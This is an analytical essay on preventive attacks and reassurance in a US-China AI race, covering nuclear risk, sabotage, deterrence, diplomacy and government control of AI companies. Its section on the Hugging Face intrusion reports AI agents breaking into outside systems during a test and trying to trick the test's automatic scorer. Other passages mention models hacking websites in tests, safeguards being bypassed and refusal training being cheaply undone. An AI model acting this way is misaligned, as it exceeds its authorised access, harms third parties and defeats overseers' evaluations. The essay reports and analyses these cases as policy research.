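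Accepting a risk of nuclear war is different from accepting the war itself. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of preventing a rival's decisive lead. A leader who weighs only the danger of that lead against the danger of nuclear war should accept a risk of war up to half the probability that the rival would otherwise gain the lead, multiplied by how bad the lead would be relative to nuclear war.

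| Chance that a decisive lead is coming | Harm from the lead | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A tenth of the harm from a nuclear war | 0.5% |
| 80% | A tenth of the harm from a nuclear war | 4% |
| 80% | As much harm as a nuclear war | 40% |

Evidence of an intelligence explosion might raise a leader's estimate from 10 to 80 percent, and the leader would then accept a risk eight times larger. Even then, missile strikes across the United States or China would probably carry a risk well above 4 percent, while a small act of sabotage probably would not. Leaders would accept much larger risks only if they thought losing their independence would be about as bad as a nuclear war.

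Leaders have accepted very large risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The crisis is weaker evidence that leaders would attack, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. It also differed from an AI race in that Kennedy could publicly show photographs of the missiles, and the Soviet Union could end the crisis by shipping them home. Photographs could not prove that an intelligence explosion was under way, and a front-runner that agreed to stop would find it hard to show that it had.

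The balance of forces was also different in 1962, when the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. China today is behind the United States in AI and also has a smaller nuclear force.

The missile crisis therefore supports the narrower conclusion that leaders may run nuclear risks by applying pressure short of an attack. In an AI crisis, that pressure could be an ultimatum, a nuclear alert or a blockade of chip shipments, any of which could escalate. Rendall and colleagues also worry that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, and that a state losing ground might automate part of its nuclear response. There is a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was designed to help launch a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Such a system could discourage a disarming strike, but it would leave less opportunity to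 correct a mistake.

### Cheaper ways to attack

Leaders who would never bomb a data centre might still approve malware that ruins a training run. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses they would bring are so clear, while smaller actions may look safer, cheaper and easier to hide. This makes covert sabotage and cyberattack much more likely than war, although they would usually delay a rival for less time.

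*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) questions whether leaders would approve even aggressive sabotage, since past sabotage has typically happened during wars. One exception is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant in peacetime. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so Stuxnet is poor evidence of what a government would dare to do to the United States or China.

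The danger from low-risk operations also adds up. If each one has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious military clash, twenty of them have about a 33 percent chance of causing at least one. A government that approved them one at a time might never notice how much risk it had accepted.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to reduce the danger by making the steps of escalation clear. Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage to open sabotage, with attacks on many data centres, or threats to targets unrelated to AI, near the top. If each government knew the other was ready to sabotage AI projects, it would be less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war.

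Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that this works only if decision-makers on both sides share some basic beliefs, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". They add that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but do not judge which danger is greater.

A clear escalation ladder would also be of limited use to investigators who had just found an intruder. An attacker might put malware in a data centre's power system to spy, to spoil one experiment or to black out a city, and the victim would have to guess how far the attacker meant to escalate.

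### How a target could raise the cost

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches. One of them, *protect and preempt*, means making an attack less likely to succeed. Better defences may also force an attacker to mount a larger operation, which costs more and is harder to hide. But this approach includes striking the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which could start the war that the target wanted to avoid.

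*Threaten and respond* means making the attacker fear punishment. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return may not deter a state that is losing the race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The target therefore has to threaten something the attacker values more, but the attacker may doubt that the target would follow through. For example, few leaders would believe a threat to answer a hack with nuclear weapons.

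*Reassure and reward* means making peace more attractive. If a rival receives technology or trade as long as it behaves well, it would lose those benefits by attacking. Withdrawing a benefit is also safer than launching missiles, so the target of an attack could do it on weaker evidence. Mueller thinks this approach is more promising for other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

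Threats work poorly when the victim cannot tell who attacked it. A state cannot bomb American data centres anonymously, but it may hope to keep a cyberattack secret. The punishment that an attacker should expect is:

chance that the victim identifies it × chance that the victim retaliates × harm from the retaliation

Suppose an attack is worth 10 units to the attacker, and the victim threatens to do 40 units of harm in return.

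| Case | Identified | Retaliates | Harm | Expected punishment | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | 100% | 90% | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Cyberattack | 40% | 50% | 40 | 8 | No |
| Cyberattack, harsher threat | 40% | 30% | 60 | 7.2 | No |
| Cyberattack, better identification | 70% | 50% | 40 | 14 | Yes |

A harsher threat can deter less if the attacker is less likely to believe it. Getting better at identifying attackers helps in every case, and Mueller considers it one of the few measures with no drawback, because it does not threaten anyone who does not attack.

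Governments also have to decide how precise their threats should be. A clear red line is easier to believe, but a rival then knows how far it can safely go. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, largely classified plan and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. The responses it suggests include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are more believable threats than military action.

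Some ways of making a threat believable would make an attack deadlier. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilians, so that a strike on them would seem more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend building data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Remote sites would protect civilians if an attack came, but they would also give an attacker less reason to fear escalation.

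### An intrusion with no state behind it

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Investigators recorded more than 17,000 events and concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole operation, but they did not know which model the agents were using. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement.

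Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that Hugging Face reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory was involved because the attack was so sophisticated. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the AI agents behind the attack were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test for which researchers had switched off the models' safety guardrails.

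Nobody had ordered the attack. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found from the agents' records that about 700 agents had joined in, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese investigators might have traced them to OpenAI's computers. But the investigators would not have had the records of the agents' reasoning, which were the best evidence that no person had ordered the break-in. An American denial would have been hard to believe, even though it would have been true.

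Chinese officials already suspected the United States of preparing such attacks. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that in August China's foreign ministry dismissed an American hacking accusation as lacking evidence and accused the US National Security Agency of positioning itself inside Chinese infrastructure for future destructive attacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to critical infrastructure, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. An official who held these views would probably take an intrusion by an American company's agents for an American government operation. Officials in Washington might be just as suspicious of runaway Chinese agents.

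The Chinese reaction to the real incident was mild. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, presented this as an argument for openness and cooperation. But the victim was American, so the incident does not show how Beijing would respond to an attack on China.

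A runaway agent would be unlikely to start a war by itself. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and a government would still have to decide to retaliate. The danger is that the government would decide before it knew the facts. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to make important decisions before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test.

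Similar incidents may become common. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that three Anthropic models also broke into websites during tests. In *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026), experts predict that open-source models will be able within months to repeat what OpenAI's agents did. Suppose a rival state carries out one such intrusion a year. The victim knows whom to blame if nobody else is capable of it, but if criminals and runaway agents carry out three more, the rival is behind only one in four. Governments would then be more likely to punish the wrong country, and real saboteurs could blame criminals or runaway agents.

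Faster communication could help. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). A government could use it to warn the other side that a company had lost control of its agents. By mid-November, however, neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A warning would also help only if the other side trusted the government that sent it, since a state could sabotage a rival's laboratory and then report an accident.

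### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States helps the island defend itself. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

Taiwan's chip factories give both countries a reason to avoid war, because a war would probably cut off their supplies. American export controls weaken this reason for China. By limiting Chinese companies' access to the best chips, the controls slow China's AI, but they also reduce what its AI industry would lose if production in Taiwan stopped. A Chinese leader who feared an American lead might even see some benefit in a stoppage that hurt American companies more, although the rest of China's economy would suffer too.

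Leaders already at war over Taiwan would also have much less to lose by attacking AI. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI sector to pressure or weaken its opponent, even if AI had not caused the war. Iranian forces have already attacked data centres in wartime, striking Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 while fighting the United States.

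Suppose bombing a data centre in peacetime would raise the risk of nuclear war from almost zero to 5 percent. In a war that already carried a 10 percent risk, the same attack might raise it only to 12 percent. The war would also have already done most of the economic and diplomatic damage. Leaders who would never start a war over AI could therefore decide to attack a rival's data centres once they were fighting over Taiwan. If they feared the rival's AI enough, they might also try less hard to keep a crisis there from becoming a war.

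## Whether the front-runner could reassure its rival

The danger of a power shift depends on its size and on what the weaker state expects the stronger one to do with its power. Denmark does not fear British nuclear weapons, even though they could destroy Copenhagen. If China expected the United States to leave it alone, it would have little reason to risk war over an American lead.

### Britain and the rise of the United States

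Around 1900 Britain let the United States overtake it without a fight. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration of its border dispute with Venezuela, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed, though it had by far the larger navy. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a canal across Central America. Two years later the British judge on a tribunal over Alaska's border sided with the Americans against Canada.

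British leaders knew they had missed a window. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wrote in 1902 that Britain could have reduced American power to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation".

British leaders could accept this because they did not expect the Americans to threaten Britain itself. The disputes gave them some evidence about American aims. When the tribunal on Venezuela's border awarded Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, Washington accepted the result. Each concession was also small enough that Britain would remain secure even if it had misjudged the Americans.

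But Britain had other reasons to avoid a war. It could not have defended Canada, it was fighting in South Africa from 1899 to 1902, and it was starting to worry about Germany's new navy. Even a British government that distrusted the Americans might have given way. The case is good evidence that a leading state can accept a rival's rise, but weaker evidence that Britain did so because it trusted the United States.

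Several features that made American power easier for Britain to accept are missing between the United States and China.

| Britain and the United States, around 1900 | The United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|
| America's rise cost Britain influence in the Americas but did not endanger Britain itself. | A decisive AI lead could endanger the rival's independence. |
| Britain wanted American goodwill because it feared Germany. | No other state threatens both countries, though runaway AI might. |
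| Several limited disputes over eight years let Britain test American aims. | A lead might become decisive within months. |
| The two countries shared a language and had elected governments. | Each government distrusts the other's political system. |

China has nuclear weapons that could destroy American cities, a protection Britain lacked. While those weapons remain secure, misjudging American intentions would not be disastrous for China.

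### Why a promise is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not *trample* them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will bring such an advantage, but rivals who fear it will might attack. Under restraint as Patell and Guest define it, the United States could keep developing AI. It would have to give up only the option of trampling others, in exchange for a lower risk of war.

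They identify two problems with any such promise. The *power shift problem* is that a penalty that matters to the United States today may mean little once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The *type shift problem* is that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because the same people come to want more as they gain power. A Chinese leader who trusts the current American president could still fear the next one.

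The paper's formal model shows how hard the first problem is to solve. Suppose that dominance would be worth 50 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 in a preventive war. The government promises restraint and will lose 10 if it breaks its word. An aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had a decisive advantage, then break the promise for a net gain of 40. The penalty would have to be at least 50 to deter it.

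Spending money in advance to appear peaceful works even less well. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it would also gain dominance. Heavy spending by the United States would therefore not reassure the rival.

The one exception is that an aggressive government might be so afraid of losing its advantage later that it would rather fight now than accept a heavy penalty for using that advantage. Refusing the penalty would then reveal its intentions.

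### Before and after a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest suggest some measures that the United States could begin soon and others that depend on technology nobody has built. The measures differ mainly in whether they would still restrain a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

| Measure | Before a decisive advantage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Give some evidence of intentions, and breaking them would damage America's reputation | Weak, because other states could do little to punish a breach |
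| More power for Congress over the use of force | Slows a president down and raises the political cost of attacking | Uncertain, because voters may not punish a successful attack |
| Rules in AI systems that protect other countries' sovereignty | A useful signal, though the government could remove them | Strong only if nobody could remove them or build a system without them |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | A serious loss while those chips are scarce | Depends on whether the United States still needs them or could seize them |
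| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Not yet available | Strong if rivals could verify them and they made up most of the arsenal |

The measures available now have gaps. One proposed American law would have required the president to consult Congress before a combat operation involving members of the armed forces for more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can also limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders.

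Announcing such limits has risks too. If the Pentagon published special rules for AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that those weapons were close. China might also use the threat of war to extract promises that go well beyond respect for its sovereignty.

Patell and Guest doubt that the United States could reassure a rival that was certain America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Doing so might be possible with a great deal of political effort and several technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to one, and whether it would use one against others.

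A simple calculation supports this. Suppose China's leaders count losing their country's independence as a harm of 100, and an attack that would remove the danger as a harm of 20. They should attack if they think the chance of losing their independence is above 20 percent. If they are sure that America will gain a decisive advantage, America has to persuade them that the chance of its abusing that advantage is below 20 percent. If they think the chance of such an advantage is only 25 percent, America only has to persuade them that the chance of abuse is below 80 percent.

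| How likely the rival thinks a decisive advantage is | Highest chance of abuse it would tolerate before an attack costing 20 | The same for sabotage costing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20% | 2% |
| One in four | 80% | 8% |

Reassurance is much less likely to prevent sabotage than an open attack. The last column assumes that sabotage would be certain to remove the danger. If it had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the figures would rise to 8 and 32 percent, but preventing sabotage would still require far more trust.

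The promise may not have to last forever. If China's leaders expect to catch up within a few years, they only need to believe that the United States will hold back until then.

### What would stop the front-runner from changing its mind

Given the commitment problem, a good test of any promise by the front-runner is to ask what would happen if it no longer wanted to keep that promise.

#### Sharing benefits

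The rewards that Mueller discusses in the volume by Kreps and colleagues give a rival a reason not to attack. But they do not restrain the front-runner, which could stop sending medicines or money at any time.

A front-runner that shares the technology itself cannot take back a model that its rival has already copied or the knowledge that the rival's engineers have gained. Sharing also makes the power shift smaller, so the rival has less need to trust anyone. The front-runner would have to share a lot, though. In the bargaining model with a war cost of 2, the declining state waits only if its chance of winning stays above about 0.53, compared with 0.6 today. Mueller also warns that shared technology could make a rival better at attacking.

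#### Verification

To verify that the United States could not overpower them, rivals would have to confirm that its known AI systems either could not help it do so or would refuse, and that it had no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking most of the country's large computing clusters. Even a system that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with access to the model itself can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

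Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same volume, propose an easier target. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that makes military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. However, a civilian system could still invent something with military uses. Patell and Guest point out that a ban broad enough to prevent this might also block a lot of useful science.

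Inspection can reveal that a front-runner has broken its word, but cannot prevent it from doing so. If the United States expelled the inspectors, China would know that something had changed. That warning would be useful if American systems were still a year from becoming decisive, but almost useless if they were only a week away.

#### Dispersed control

The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive US government would then have to capture the chips at the same moment as it attacked, which is harder than only attacking the rival.

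The deposit would have to grow with the American industry. Suppose half of America's chips are abroad, and the number at home triples over the next two years. If the number abroad stays the same, its share falls from a half to a quarter, and losing those chips would hurt less. To keep the share at a half, the United States would have to send abroad as many new chips as it installed at home. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that while the country fears losing the race.

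Allies could provide a milder form of reassurance. Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project without China might reassure Beijing if Beijing thought America's partners would moderate American behaviour. Those partners would have to control something the project could not run without, because an American government with a decisive advantage could otherwise ignore their advice.

#### AI built to enforce the promise

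Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that a model would refuse to help its own government violate a rival's. In principle this is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, because a government that changed its mind could not use its most powerful tool against the rival.

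Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably. In a November letter to the prime minister, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said that no known method ensures a model always does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule.

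A rule that no government could remove would create its own danger, because nobody could correct it if it turned out to be badly written. To reassure its rival, a country would have to give up some control over its AI at a time when many experts fear losing control of AI altogether.

Weapons with built-in limits might be an easier way to reassure a rival. A missile that switches itself off when it enters another country's airspace needs only its location, whereas one that fires only in self-defence needs a way to determine who started a war. Both sides would have a reason to feed the self-defence missile false information. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent an unauthorised launch, but those locks restrain individual officers, not the government that holds the codes.

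Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts power to American military data centres if the United States attacks first. Their closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But the countries behind those sanctions were much stronger than Iran. No country would be strong enough to impose a penalty on one with a decisive advantage, so the penalty would have to work without outside enforcement.

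All of these measures are easier to set up before the front-runner is dominant, and the ones most likely to last leave the rival with something the front-runner cannot easily take back, such as technology, control over chips or a secure nuclear force. Accepting a secure nuclear force may require the front-runner to give up the least. If the United States accepted China's efforts to hide and protect its nuclear weapons, China would have a form of security that did not depend on American promises.

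### Making a lost race survivable

Frelinger and Mueller propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy that does not rely on the front-runner's good intentions. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They drew inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

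Resilience narrows a window of vulnerability by reducing the harm of being behind. In the example above, a state that expected a harm of 100 from its rival's lead would attack at a 20 percent chance of suffering it. If resilience cut the harm to 30, the state would attack only if the chance was above 67 percent. Resilience also makes an attack less likely to work.

However, American resilience would mainly calm American leaders. China's leaders would fear an American lead just as much unless China became more resilient too. The strategy also conflicts with one form of reassurance. Mueller notes that a state can reassure a rival by staying vulnerable to punishment, but making its data centres harder to destroy would reduce that vulnerability.

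Michael Mazarr of RAND combines resilience with promises in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, but thinks the promises could be a basis for further steps.

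| Strategy | How it narrows a window | When it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | The rival expects less harm from the front-runner's lead. | The rival is certain that the lead will be decisive. |
| AGI Rideout | Losing the race does less damage, and attacks on AI achieve less. | Only one side becomes resilient. |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Neither side falls far behind or expects an attack on its AI. | One side makes a sudden breakthrough. |

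Mazarr's strategy depends most on his view that superintelligence will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields. That would give each side time to respond to the other's gains. He acknowledges that leaders might think differently if they faced one clear threshold. AI progress sped up sharply in 2026, which makes it riskier to plan only for a gradual transition, though it does not prove him wrong.

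AGI Rideout is more robust because it does not require the rival to believe anything, and a country can start on it alone. It would work best alongside some form of restraint, because resilience limits what a lead can do but not how the front-runner would use whatever power remained.

Mueller adds a less demanding suggestion, that the country in the lead should not exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. But he concedes that Washington has little influence over this compared with companies that attract investment by making large claims. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments believe actions over words. China would probably give more weight to American export controls than to a speech about restraint.

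### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun formal talks but have agreed on little of substance. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it an AI dialogue. The American name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had started.

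These talks could help with the type shift problem, since regular meetings let each side notice if the other's aims are changing. But the talks are for exchanging views, and neither government's announcement included a promise not to use a decisive advantage.

That month, all the members of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, backed an American framework that favors existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) notes that the members still disagreed about oversight and safety. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that in the same week, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI.

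Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20 in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets them out. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

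The Compact is mainly about loss of control and misuse of AI. None of the four guardrails would stop a government from using a well-controlled AI to dominate another country. The first, under which systems should do what people want, is also hard to reconcile with an AI that refuses its own government's orders.

Still, the Compact could help indirectly. Both countries would suffer if AI escaped human control, so they may find it easier to cooperate on preventing that than on the balance of power. Independent experts who inspected laboratories for safety would also learn how to inspect without revealing trade secrets, and any promise of restraint would need that kind of inspection.

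Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Beijing may be sceptical, since Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. The best time to agree on inspections is probably while the gap between them is still only months, because a country already certain of winning would have much less reason to let inspectors in.

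## When the lead belongs to private companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest AI systems, not the governments now talking to each other about AI. Window theory assumes that a state controls the power it gains. For example, the tsar would have commanded the soldiers Russia planned to add to its army by 1917. In 2026, however, an AI lead belongs to a company, which its government can regulate, pay or threaten but does not command.

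A foreign state, a competing company and the leading AI company's own government might each want to act before that company grows stronger. The five conditions apply differently to each.

| Condition | A foreign state | The company's own government | A competing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large and measurable power shift | Large only if the home state can use the company's AI; hard to see from abroad | Possible, and the government can ask for access | Large for the business, but not a threat to anyone's territory |
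| An advantage from moving first | About the same as against a state | Strong while legal orders still work | Small, because copying helps more than destroying |
| Confident leaders or executives | Less likely, because they must predict both a company and a government | Likely, though courts may surprise them | Less likely, because courts and police stand in the way |
| Low expected costs | Lower for sabotage and for sites in other countries | Low | Low for hiring and copying, high for attacks |
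| Expected hostility | Depends on the company and on its government | Usually low | Strong, but commercial |

### Switching a model off

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it can stop a company's most advanced AI. Two months earlier Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause it can't be interpreted as a licensing requirement.

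Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export law instead. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts that Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that it had done so by midnight.

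The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

After two weeks, the commerce secretary let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

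By then OpenAI had changed its own plans, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It got approval for a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that Congress never explicitly authorised any of this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise concluded that the government now had a licensing regime in practice. By mid-October the government had still not published the voluntary framework (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

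### Making a company cooperate

The government has found it much harder to make a company's AI available for every purpose it wants. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, traces the dispute to a January memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for all the Pentagon's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use".

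In February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) describes the act as a law passed to boost production for the Korean War. He instead labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a ban on government use of its AI.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March a court in California ordered a halt to the ban, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Judges hearing a separate case in Washington in May seemed less sympathetic, and two of the three questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In August another ruling went against the Pentagon, but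 Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The government had taken two models off the market in an evening, but after half a year of threats and lawsuits it had not won the right to use Anthropic's models as it wished.

### Whether a company's lead is its country's lead

A foreign state has more to fear from a government that can use a company's AI than from one that can only switch it off. How much more depends on how long each government needs to get hold of its own companies' best systems:

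lead between governments = lead between companies − time the front-runner's government needs + time the rival's government needs

Suppose that American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the Chinese government can put a Chinese company's AI to military use within a month.

| Time the American government needs | Lead between the two governments |
|---|---|
| 1 month, because the company is willing | 7 months |
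| 6 months, because the company resists | 2 months |
| 12 months, because the company keeps winning in court | China is 4 months ahead |

The figures are invented, but they show that a government with tight control over its companies can make up for a large technical lag.

One company's refusal would reduce the United States' lead by less than the table suggests, because the government can buy from another. OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems during the dispute with Anthropic. If OpenAI's best model were two months behind Anthropic's and available within a month, the government would keep a lead of five months. It would depend on a single company only if that company were far ahead of the others.

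China's government faces fewer obstacles. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls China's AI enterprise "more centrally controlled". A 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist intelligence work, and chatbots need official clearance before the public can use them. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese AI company is unlikely to spend half a year in court refusing the army's terms. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign armed forces can download them too, and China's government gains little advantage from them.

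Mueller suggests that China's leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control AGI built by an American company. That doubt would make an American lead less threatening to them militarily but harder to negotiate over, because the president could not guarantee what the company would do and might force it to break its own promises.

There is some evidence that China does not distinguish between the abilities of private AI companies and those of the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any person at the board game Go. The analysts consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, even though the laboratory was based in London. Patell and Guest add that the American government can buy AI capabilities from the companies that own them. It has already awarded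 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

The events of June probably strengthened this view. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), a short, neutral report, said Washington had barred every foreign national from two American models on national security grounds. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that the United States treats its companies' best AI as a national asset.

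Neither the June letter nor the executive order would reassure that official, because both concern who outside the company can use a model. Anthropic's American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor while the rest of the world had no access. The limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon would do little to reassure the official either, because one protects Americans from surveillance and the other rules out a single type of weapon. The government could still use Claude to plan an attack on China without violating either limit.

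So a foreign state has good reason to treat a company's lead as the lead of the company's home government, minus a delay that is probably short if the company is willing. A crisis would shorten the delay further, since companies and judges are more likely to defer to a president when war seems close.

### Whether an attack on a company is an attack on its state

A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia is an attack on the United States, even if a private company owns the building. Leaders who order other kinds of attack may hope that the target's private ownership will soften the US response.

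In 2014 North Korean hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures, a film studio in California, over a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. President Obama called the attack cyber-vandalism rather than an act of war and responded with sanctions. Wiping out a leading AI company's models would do far more strategic damage, so the government might respond more forcefully. But the case suggests that a state can launch a destructive cyberattack on a company in the United States without provoking a military response.

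American companies also run data centres in other countries, where the legal position is weaker.

| Attack | State whose territory is attacked | Probable American response |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a site in the United States | United States | Military |
| Cyberattack on the same site | United States | Sanctions, prosecutions or a cyberattack in return |
| Missile strike on an American company's site abroad | The host country | Uncertain; stronger if the host is an ally or Americans die |
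| Sabotage of a site abroad | The host country | Possibly none in public |

Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf do not settle what would happen in peacetime.

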